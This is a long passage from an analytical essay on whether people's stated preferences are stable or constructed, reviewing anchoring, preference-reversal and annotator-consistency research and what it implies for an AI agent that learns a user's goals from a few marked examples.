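The third experiment made the sounds and payments ten times larger and used social security digits as anchors. It also showed how much the order of the questions could matter. One group priced the sounds from shortest to longest, and the other from longest to shortest:

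| Length of sound | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The groups' first prices were fairly close even though one group's sound was six times as long as the other's, which suggests that people had little idea what to charge. Each group then adjusted its prices sensibly from that starting point, so the group that began with the shortest sound asked for about $1.90 more for the same 300-second sound.

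Competition didn't remove the anchor's effect either. In the fourth experiment, participants bid against each other in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen. Bids within a group grew more alike, but they converged on a level that depended on that group's anchor.

The fifth experiment is especially relevant to learning from examples because it tested whether later cues could undo the first. Forty-four students heard three different but similarly unpleasant sounds, each with its own anchor. Half saw anchors of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the others saw them in reverse. For the third sound, students who had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 and just seen 10 asked for 63. The first anchor therefore affected their answers more than the latest one.

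The effect didn't require money. In the last experiment, people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. To avoid the drink, those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it, and those whose first question mentioned three minutes, an average of 162 seconds.

After the third experiment, participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and their anchors made no significant difference to where they put it. After the fifth, the anchors didn't significantly affect whether people would rather hear the noise or have a finger squeezed in a vice. People seem to have had some idea how bad the noise was compared with other things, but little idea how to put a price on it.

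### Does the anchoring effect replicate?

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the second experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Participants asked for an average of 25.2 cents after seeing the high anchor and 19.6 cents after seeing the low one. The difference was 29%, compared with 50% in the original, and was not statistically significant. The replication followed Ariely and colleagues in counting every price above 100 cents as 101, and the difference disappeared when prices were left as participants stated them. Maniadis and his colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from one small experiment, and could not make a full comparison because the original data had been lost.

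Three behavioural researchers replied on Data Colada, a blog they sign with their first names. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued that the replication was too imprecise to count as a failure. Its effect was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original, but the margin of error included everything from no effect to a sizeable 0.64. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for an anchor to lower them. The length of the sound also had a smaller effect than in the original, and the anchor's effect relative to it was about the same as before.

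This reply argues convincingly that the replication can't rule out a large effect, but the replication doesn't confirm one either. Independent evidence is also more important than usual here because in 2026 a journal retracted a different paper by Ariely, about deadlines, after Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, concluded that its data had been tampered with or fabricated. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that this was his second retraction and that two other papers have received expressions of concern. *Coherent Arbitrariness* is not among these papers.

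Other researchers have repeated the classroom experiment with ordinary products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found no effect in a 2012 attempt. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three more experiments in which people could actually buy the products, and found a smaller effect than the original. For the four products in their first experiment that resembled the original ones, people with the highest anchors would pay 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as people with the lowest. The ratios were 2.2 to 3.5 in the original and 0.8 to 0.9 in the failed replication. Numbers drawn from a deck of cards had about as much effect as social security digits.

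The most serious challenge comes from a larger study. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) gave each of 316 participants a bottle of wine and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price. Participants said whether they would sell the bottle for that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. Those who rolled high asked for €6.07 on average and those who rolled low asked for €5.79, a difference small enough to be chance. The study was large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the size the researchers were looking for.

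Ioannidis and colleagues then compared earlier experiments that used real payoffs. Anchors had a clear effect when participants could have thought the number was related to the product's value, and none when it was obviously random. They conclude that people mistake an irrelevant number for useful information. Even social security digits may have seemed informative, since about a third of participants in one earlier study said they had thought so.

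The noise experiment provides some evidence against the explanation that people treat anchors as information. If they did, the third anchor should have had as much effect as the first, but it didn't. However, that experiment had only 44 participants, and the evidence on obviously random anchors comes from just two papers, so the evidence is limited on both sides.

The dispute about random numbers matters less for a system that learns from examples. A user who sees three sample negotiations has good reason to think that someone chose them because they are typical or because they show what the agent can do. Sample negotiations therefore usually look informative, so they can act as anchors even if anchors must look informative to work.

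The broadest estimate comes from *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides that combines 53 studies from 24 articles. They measured the correlation between the anchor and the price people stated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.29 assuming all the studies estimated the same effect, and 0.27 allowing the true effect to vary between studies. It was 0.21 for explicitly random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product. In the original classroom experiment, the correlations ranged from about 0.32 to 0.52.

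A correlation of 0.27 means that the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's prices. Effects varied widely between studies and tended to be smaller in later ones, but paying participants according to their answers made no clear difference. These results suggest that anchoring is real but usually modest, and that the threefold difference in the price of a keyboard is not typical. They don't show that most stated preferences are arbitrary. The remaining 93% of the variation isn't all stable preference either, since it includes noise and every other influence on the answers.

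### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Whatever the size of the anchoring effect, consistent answers do not prove that a person had a preference before she was asked. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers all her earlier choices and wants to avoid contradicting herself will never make intransitive choices. This is true whether she had a preference at the start or made one up at the first question.

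Suppose the new hire is sure that one change of offer is too few to count as versatile and that three are enough, but she has no view about two. In the first sample, Alice changes her offer twice. The new hire has to answer, so she marks it yes, though she might have marked it no on another day. She then marks every negotiation with two changes the same way. If she had started with a no, her marks would have been just as consistent, but her agent would have learned that two changes are too few.

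Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a preference existed beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of users who already have a standard give consistent marks, and so do 90% of users who invent one and stick to it. If the two kinds of user are equally common, the probability that a user with consistent marks had a standard beforehand is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, up from 50% before seeing the marks. Inconsistent marks would be more informative, lowering the probability to 33%.

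Some parts of a short specification are probably more vulnerable than others. Anchors changed the prices people put on a noise, but had no detectable effect on how they ranked it among other annoyances. A yes-or-no mark is more like a price, because it depends on where the user draws the line. Asking her to rank the negotiations would avoid that problem but introduce another, because people tend to give the most important feature too much weight when they choose. The agreement about keyboards and wines also may not reflect personal taste, since students could have known that a keyboard usually costs more than a trackball and that experts preferred one of the wines.

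Ariely and colleagues could detect the arbitrary part of their students' prices only because different students had different social security numbers. Any one student's six prices would have looked as if she knew what the products were worth to her. A system that collects three marks from one user has only one starting point and nothing to compare it with.

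## The case that stable preferences lie beneath the answers

Few people have ever had to put a price on a gamble or an unpleasant noise. Defenders of stable preferences argue that people in the experiments were answering an odd question for the first time, before they had worked out what they wanted. On this account, practice leads people to answers that reflect the preferences they had from the start.

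### Practice, feedback and incentives

Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit the preference reversals, developed this argument in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His *discovered preference hypothesis* is that everyone has coherent preferences but may not act on them at first. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, explains that Plott treats rationality as a "process of discovery". On this view, biases can sway people facing an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they make choices that reflect their underlying preferences.

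If the hypothesis is right, preference reversals should disappear when people repeat the task for money and see the results. Two well-known experiments seemed to confirm this. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, used a money pump, a cycle of trades that loses money, on anyone whose choices and prices conflicted. Participants soon stopped contradicting themselves, even with new pairs of bets. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that later researchers found the learning carried over even to hypothetical gambles whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People learned mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot.

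Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used a second-price selling auction, in which several people who own the same bet each state the lowest price they would accept. The person who asks for the least sells her bet and receives the second-lowest price. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, whether or not money was at stake. After five rounds, participants' prices mostly agreed with their choices, and the remaining contradictions ran about equally in both directions, as random errors would.

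### Revealed or trained?

People lose money in a money pump because their choices are inconsistent, not because they are wrong about what they want. A player who chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot can stop her losses by lowering that price or by choosing the long shot instead. Either change makes her consistent, but neither shows which of her original answers, if either, matched a preference she already had. Loomes and colleagues add that people rarely learn to be consistent this way in ordinary life, because outside confidence tricks they seldom lose money within minutes of contradicting themselves.

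The auctions have a subtler problem, which Loomes and colleagues call *shaping*. People may move their valuations towards the prices they have just seen, even when those prices contain no information about what the item is worth to them. In a second-price selling auction, the market price is set near the lowest asking prices, so shaping lowers most people's valuations. The long shot's price can fall further because its large prize makes a wide range of prices seem reasonable. Reversals would therefore become rarer even if nobody had discovered anything about their own preferences. In Cox and Grether's auctions, asking prices did follow earlier market prices.

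Knetsch, Tang and Thaler separated the two explanations more clearly by running repeated auctions for coffee mugs with ten bidders. Bids rose from round to round when the second-highest bid set the price, and fell when the ninth-highest bid set it. If the bidders had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the two groups' bids should have converged.

Loomes and colleagues designed their experiment to reduce this bias. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven and set each price at the group's median bid, so that shaping would not push valuations systematically up or down. The students bought and sold two bets in auctions of six rounds each, then chose between them. The safer bet gave an 81% chance of winning £4, and the long shot gave a 19% chance of winning £18.

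| Measure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus buying price, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average selling price minus buying price, safer bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Chose safer bet, higher selling price for long shot | 49 students | 42 students |
| Chose long shot, higher selling price for safer bet | 10 students | 19 students |
| Chose safer bet, higher buying price for long shot | 39 students | 41 students |
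| Chose long shot, higher buying price for safer bet | 10 students | 12 students |

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. This gap shrank with experience, and by the sixth round it was no longer statistically significant among the traders whose bids set the price. The reversals hardly changed, and with selling prices their total rose slightly, from 59 to 61.

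Loomes and colleagues suggest that the gap comes partly from bargaining habits, such as asking high and bidding low, which people drop once they understand the auction. Reversals come from the way people work out a price, and an auction gives them no reason to think their method is wrong. The students chose between the bets only once, so the experiment can't rule out that more practice at choosing would have helped. But it shows that a market can remove one inconsistency and leave another almost unchanged.

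Evidence on whether experience makes choices more rational is mixed. Sugden recalls that people in his group's tests often kept violating the standard theory after repeated, paid experience, while Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, cite several experiments in which choices did become more rational with practice. Kahneman objected that the hypothesis uses psychology to explain only people's mistakes, as if good choices needed no explanation. He compared this to studying visual illusions separately from accurate sight. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, so studying the illusion helps researchers understand how people judge distance in general. Similarly, the shortcuts that cause reversals may also produce people's sensible prices.

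Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis gives little reassurance to someone who specifies a goal with three examples. Plott argues that people reveal their preferences after practice, feedback and incentives. The new hire marks three negotiations on her first attempt, without learning what happens when an agent acts on her marks, so her answers are the least trustworthy kind by Plott's reasoning.

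### The medium pillow

Another defence of stable preferences depends less on practice than on what people are judging. A shopper who reads that a pillow is "medium" may not know whether she would like it, but could find out by lying on it. Simonson (2007) argues in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* that much of the evidence for constructed preferences reflects this kind of difficulty. People find it hard to evaluate an absolute amount or a trade-off, so they use whatever comparison is available. Simonson accepts that construction is often important, but objects that researchers have drawn sweeping conclusions from rather unusual tasks.

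Simonson argues that inherent preferences matter most when comparisons are less prominent, especially when people experience the thing itself. People can even have inherent preferences for things that do not exist yet. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) discusses Simonson's example of the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive remote. Before the Wii existed, nobody could have asked for such a remote, but many people may already have been disposed to enjoy lifelike games.

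Simonson's argument explains why anchors changed the price people put on a noise, which is an absolute judgment, but didn't change how they ranked it among other annoyances. It doesn't explain why the effect on prices persisted as people kept hearing the noise. People may learn from experience how much they dislike a noise without learning how many cents that dislike is worth.

James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne argue in their reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), that preferences can be both constructed and stable. A person who has never memorised the product of 17 and 24 still gets 408 every time she works it out. Likewise, the new hire might work out afresh whether each negotiation was versatile and still reach the same verdicts, because she starts from the same dislike of confrontation and reasons in the same way. Stable verdicts would then show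 that her dislike and her way of reasoning last, not that she already had a preference about versatility.

Bettman, Luce and Payne also deny that experience is a neutral test, because context can affect how much people enjoy something as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. They find the word "inherent" unclear, too. Kivetz and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to Simonson, concede that the idea is hard to test. Simonson immediately liked a particular pillow, which might have revealed a dormant preference, but something about the shop might also have made the pillow appealing.

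Kivetz and colleagues point out that some famous demonstrations that preferences are constructed work only if people have underlying preferences. Suppose a shop sells a cheap, slow computer and an expensive, fast one, then adds a third that is as expensive as the fast one but slightly slower. The third computer tends to draw buyers to the fast one, which now looks good by comparison. This can happen only if buyers already prefer more speed to less at the same price. But they seem to lack a settled view of how much extra speed is worth.

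One way to combine the two kinds of preference is an equation that Kivetz and colleagues take from Tversky and Simonson:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S)

Here v(x) is the lasting value of option x to the person, g(x, S) is what the set of available options S adds to it, and θ is the weight of that context. If θ is zero, only the lasting value matters and the ordinary choice model applies. If θ is large, the other options can determine the answer. The two schools disagree about the size of θ, which could easily be small for pillows and large for gambles.

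### What experience changes

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, propose that people construct preferences when they first meet a kind of product and that these preferences become stable with experience, so both schools are right at different times. A first-time parent doesn't know whether to want a heavy pushchair because it is steady or a light one because it is easy to steer, but after owning a heavy one she knows she wants a light one.

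Their first study tried to find out which part of experience matters. It used 84 students and a set of annoying sounds, which varied in loudness, length and the number of points that listeners earned towards their pay. Each student began with 20 rounds of one of four kinds of experience:

- reading descriptions of the sounds
- reading the descriptions and hearing the sounds
- making easy choices between two sounds, where one was identical to the other but earned fewer points, then hearing the chosen sound
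- making hard choices, where each sound was better in some respect, then hearing the chosen sound

All the students then made 45 choices among ten new sounds and rated the ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a choice as a violation if the student later rated the chosen sound lower than the rejected one. Among students who had only heard the sounds beforehand, violations fell from 35% of their first choices to 21% of their last. Only the group that had practised hard choices showed no significant decline, perhaps because their preferences had settled earlier. But the groups' total violations did not differ significantly in the planned comparisons, so the evidence that hard choices settle preferences better is weak.

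The results for confidence were clearer. Students who had practised easy choices were significantly more confident in their later choices than students who had practised hard ones, but no more consistent. The easy practice seems to have convinced them that they knew what they liked. A user who marks one excellent negotiation and one terrible one may be falsely reassured in the same way.

In the second study, 182 students looked at pairs of products such as bicycles and computers. Half chose between the products and half only read about them. All then rated each feature's importance and gave a range of acceptable values around their rating. Those who had chosen gave narrower ranges, though the difference was only marginally significant. The students were judging importance for the average student, so the study provides little evidence about their own tastes.

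The third study did ask about personal tastes. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens in the study. Over the 12 choices, they became faster, and their ranges for the importance of price, capacity and power narrowed. In the first six choices, they failed to pick the oven they rated highest of the three 60% of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 67% expected from picking at random. In the last six, they still failed to pick it 49% of the time.

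Even this improvement has another possible explanation. The ratings came last, so the later choices were closer to them in time. If a student's preferences had wandered throughout the session, her last choices would still have matched her ratings better than her first choices did. The doubts about some of Ariely's other papers are another reason to want independent replications.

Even if experience stabilises preferences, people may not be uncovering a fixed baseline. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish settling on a taste from acquiring one. Most people dislike their first sip of beer, start with sweeter and lighter kinds, and later come to like bitter ones. The experienced drinker has a stable preference, but it would be odd to say she had it at the first sip. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, observe that people can discover a hidden preference by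 trying something once. If someone comes to like something only after months of practice, it is more natural to say they acquired the preference.

### How long a shift lasts

The best evidence for a baseline comes from measuring people's preferences before, during and after a decision. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2007), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues asked 28 students to imagine looking for a marketing job. The students rated possible job features, such as a long commute or a private office, from −5 to +5, then chose between two offers. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid $600 below the industry average and gave little holiday. The other paid $800 above the average and gave more holiday, but had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle. The students rated the features again straight after choosing and a week later.

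In a second experiment, 82 students made the same choice and then another, between two jobs that differed in location, friends at work, prospects of promotion and training. They gave their final ratings within about 15 minutes. The table shows how far, on average, students' ratings leaned towards the job they chose.

| Choice | Before | Just after choosing | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10, after a week |
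| Second experiment, same jobs | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90, within 15 minutes |
| Second experiment, new jobs | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01, after 10 minutes |

Students came to like the features of their chosen job more and those of the other job less, which made a close decision feel clearer. On average, they already leaned towards the job they chose, so deciding strengthened their preferences instead of reversing them. Ten minutes after the second choice, most of the shift had disappeared, and a week after the first choice there was no sign of it.

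The exception was the students in the second experiment who chose the better-paid job with the cubicle. Their lean towards it was 0.31 before the decision and still 1.19 afterwards. Simon and colleagues describe them as one of four groups, but they were also the largest, with 63% of the students. The researchers have no clear explanation for the exception, though the corresponding students in the first experiment returned to their earlier ratings after a week.

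The return of the ratings to their starting point is hard to reconcile with the idea that people start from nothing whenever they answer. Something in the students outlasted the decision, but it may have been a consistent way of constructing answers rather than a finished preference. The first and last questionnaires asked about each feature in the same neutral way, while the middle one named the job that offered it. Students who constructed their answers in the same way each time would therefore also have returned to their original ratings.

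The students had no real job at stake, and everyone knows what a long commute is like. Simon and colleagues expect more lasting effects when people meet unfamiliar features or keep revisiting a decision. Even if every shift fades, it matters when a system collects the examples it learns from. If the new hire's marks record her preferences at the moment of decision, those preferences may become less extreme within minutes while her agent keeps learning from the exaggerated version.

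### Firm orderings, loose magnitudes

An intermediate position explains more of this evidence than either extreme. On this view, a person's preferences cover a range, and the question determines where in that range their answer falls. This extends Ariely and colleagues' idea of a range of acceptable prices to preferences in general. Loomes and colleagues consider a similar explanation for preference reversals. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that people have lasting dispositions, such as wanting a faster computer, but construct the value of a particular processor when they choose.

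The student from the earlier example would pay $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If a low anchor puts her a fifth of the way up both ranges, she will offer $10 and $18. If a high anchor puts her four-fifths of the way up, she will offer $25 and $42. The higher anchor more than doubles her prices, but she still values the rare wine more.

The ordering becomes less reliable when one range is much wider than the other. The safer bet in Loomes and colleagues' experiment paid at most £4, so a player might think it worth between £2.50 and £3.50. She might think the long shot worth between £2 and £6. The safer bet is worth more if she compares the bottoms of the ranges (£2.50 to £2), but the long shot is worth more if she compares the middles (£4 to £3). If she picks a price at random from each range, she will price the long shot higher 75% of the time, even if she would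 always choose the safer bet. More rounds of trading won't necessarily change this. In the experiment, the spread of differences between students' buying and selling prices barely narrowed.

The same reasoning shows when an example should be reliable. Suppose two options have ranges of equal width w, their midpoints are a distance d apart, and each answer falls at random within its range. If d is smaller than w, the option with the lower midpoint comes out ahead with probability

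½(1 − d/w)²

This never happens if d is at least as large as w. With midpoints one unit apart, the probability is 28% when the ranges are four units wide, 12.5% when they are two, and zero when they are one. Options that are further apart make an example safer, and so does experience if it narrows the ranges.

The range view therefore predicts that people's examples are trustworthy when the options are clearly different and familiar, preferably from experience, and untrustworthy when the options are new or the trade-off requires fine distinctions. We can probably trust the new hire's preference for a negotiator who listens over one who insults her future manager, because she has dealt with both kinds of people. Her marks are a less reliable guide to how much salary she would give up for goodwill. Comparing a familiar style with a strange one is also risky, even if she feels strongly about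 the familiar one, because her range for the strange one may be very wide.

Helping people consult their tastes before they choose may make their answers steadier. Carlson and Bond (2006) found that when people first saw a list of possible features, such as a leather, nylon or rubber base for a backpack, they spontaneously formed judgments such as liking nylon. These judgments made their choices less susceptible to context. People may have been retrieving lasting tastes or forming new ones shortly before they chose, but the range view predicts steadier choices in both cases.

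The view could become impossible to refute if its defenders explained every reversal by saying the ranges must have overlapped. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's ranges first and then predict which answers would change. Asking people how sure they are may not be enough, given how confident Hoeffler and Ariely's students became after a few easy choices.

People's reactions to their own conflicting answers are also evidence. In correspondence that Sugden published, Kahneman described informally testing these reactions with two problems. In the first, people imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they have lost either their ticket or cash of the same value. Those who first said they would not replace a lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, but those who considered the cash first kept to their decision to buy. People seemed to recognise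 one answer as more truly theirs. The second problem described the same outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. When people saw that they had answered the two versions differently, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed truer to them. Kahneman concluded that for some choices there is no true preference.

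## Whether people repeat their judgments of AI output

If people's preferences cover a range, their answers should be consistent when the options are far apart and less consistent when they are close. Researchers can check this by measuring *test-retest agreement*, which is how often a person gives the same judgment when asked about the same item again later. They have rarely measured it for AI output, because the people who label training data seldom see the same response twice. Existing studies find that people change a sizeable minority of their answers, though some of the most quoted figures measure something else.

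### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds by how much they reveal about the annotators' values. One kind, the *non-attitude*, is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

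A constructed preference shows which considerations the person weighed, but a different context might have brought others to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread response or a misunderstood scale. A genuine preference reflects the person's real values or tastes, although these may not be fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues would handle each of the four kinds differently. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, find a better way to ask the question if people are constructing their answers, fix the task if it produces artifacts, and train on the genuine preferences. They think many everyday judgments are genuine, especially when one response is clearly better than the other, but they worry about harder judgments, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

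### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is in two datasets. In PRISM, participants scored language models' replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

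The PRISM figure is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. The rest compared different replies, which a person with preferences would be expected to score differently. In an appendix, 55% of about 44,000 PRISM pairs are inconsistent, but these pairs may also compare different replies. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, each opening with up to four replies to one prompt, so the openings alone could supply up to about 48,000 pairs of different replies.

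In 44 cases, a person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and assigned it to one of their four kinds.

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
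| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 |

The researchers picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They acknowledge this, and also that the classification depended on their own interpretation. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, which mostly reflects their view that nobody has preferences about pleasantries. They may well be right, but few users would mind if their agent's greeting were based on a non-attitude.

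It is also unclear whether people gave these scores on separate occasions. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), up to four models answered a participant's first message. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, writing two replies to each later message. Two replies from one model can be identical, especially when short, so some participants may have scored the same words twice on the same screen.

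In one published PRISM example, a participant wrote, "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice," and gave scores of 100 and 50 to two identical replies that mentioned investing money. The participant is unlikely to have sent that message in two separate conversations and received the same reply both times, so both copies probably came from one conversation. In four of the nine published examples, one of the scores is exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may have scored one copy and left the slider for the other untouched.

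Even when the occasions were separate, the other replies on the screen may have affected the scores. A participant might reasonably score a bland answer about Kanye 87 beside three evasive ones and 54 beside three thoughtful ones. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers from participants so that scores in one conversation would not influence scores in another, but participants still saw competing replies together. If those replies changed the scores, participants had preferences that depended on context, rather than no preferences. We can't tell from the 44 cases how often this happened.

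### Two requests to sabotage a reactor

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test whether wording changes people's judgments. They found seven pairs of similar requests. One researcher judged that three pairs were the same request in different words and that the requests in the other four differed in how harmful they were.

In the most striking pair, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The table shows the results for all three pairs that the researcher considered equivalent.

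| Subject of both requests | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 70.8% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

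The reactor pair is harder to interpret than the annotator's scores of 100 and 0 suggest. On average, people rated the first request 15 points more harmful, so they may have noticed a difference that the researcher discounted. Ignoring alarms sounds reckless, whereas getting more power from a reactor could be an engineer's job. The app pair is better evidence of unstable judgment because its two averages are almost equal, yet more than a fifth of people gave scores over 30 points apart. Nearly everyone was consistent about the bankers' education, which is plainly harmless. The range view predicts this difference between the app and banker pairs.

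The overall figure of 35.7% is misleading because it includes the four pairs whose requests the researcher expected people to rate differently. One of these pairs combined a request about how a school records grades with one about which personal details it keeps on its pupils. Of the 240 pairs of ratings counted as inconsistent, about 106 differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researcher expected. Such differences were likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two of them into the final set.

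Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded requests. Average ratings shifted by 17.7 points, but only about 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, and the sample is too small to add much evidence.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful. They also found that the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. If both findings hold, inconsistent annotators would make a safety system trained on everyone's ratings too permissive.

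However, nobody judged anything twice, and "inconsistent" here refers to how much a person's ratings varied across requests on the same theme. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation they would expect in a random selection of that person's ratings.

Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a nurse's question to a plea for instructions. One annotator rates all five 90, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second annotator's ratings vary more within the theme, so they tend to look less consistent, but this annotator may be paying closer attention to the differences between the requests. Both annotators might give the same ratings a week later. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the requests were, so some of the variation that this measure counts as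 instability is probably good judgment.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which panels of five annotators decided each request by majority vote. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 requests, removing the less consistent half changed 11.3% of verdicts. The published figure seems to add the two counts together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The simulation shows that a small panel's verdict depends on who is on it, but not that unstable judgments cause the differences.

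### Inattention and noise

Some of these inconsistencies could come from people who were bored or in a hurry. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and give steady answers to unambiguous items, and that they vary with wording and content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of them. But someone can pass an attention check and still pay no attention to repetitive items such as greetings, and the researchers themselves count answers from people who probably did not read the AI's reply as measurement artifacts.

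A more technical objection is that engineers already know how to handle noisy answers. They can extend the choice model to give each annotator an error rate and each item a difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this often works. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, she weakly prefers A, and training on that preference is reasonable.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that the same 75% can have several causes. One person may be torn between two good considerations, another may favour whichever response appears first, and a third may have no view and be following some feature of the wording. The error rate can be the same in all three cases, so the engineer can't use it to decide whether to keep the answers, change the layout or discard the answers. This is a good argument for the four categories, and it holds despite the problems with the data. They also argue that ordinary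 noise models can't handle errors that lean towards permissiveness, but this argument relies on the doubtful measure of consistency. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce better reward models.

### Principles that last two years

Broad statements about how an AI should behave are much more durable. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants nearly two years after they had written a few sentences on this. Over that time, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When shown their old statements, 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences, and 46.8% chose to edit them, mostly lightly.

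People can agree with their earlier words more easily than they can produce them again, and they sometimes accept a choice as their own after an experimenter has secretly swapped it for another. Many of the statements also expressed preferences for qualities such as factual accuracy and professionalism, which few people would reject. Still, nearly everyone endorsed these preferences two years later, so it seems unlikely that a single session created them.

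Lasting principles may do little to determine particular judgments, though. In the original PRISM study, participants rated how important a quality was before using the models. Those ratings correlated only weakly with how important they said the quality had been when they chose a reply. In the later experiment, participants scored and ranked four conversations they had just had with different models. The model with the highest score was ranked first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. Scoring and ranking are different tasks, so this isn't a pure retest, but it shows how much a particular judgment can change within minutes.

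The new hire might therefore mark the same sample negotiation differently next week, even if two years from now she still wants an agent that preserves goodwill. Her three marks are judgments of particular samples, so the repeatability of such judgments matters most in her case.

### The same answers, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of people's judgments of AI answers. The study examined whether people like AI assistants to use remembered facts about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and facts about themselves. For each question, they compared two answers, one written with access to those facts and one without. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same.

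Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

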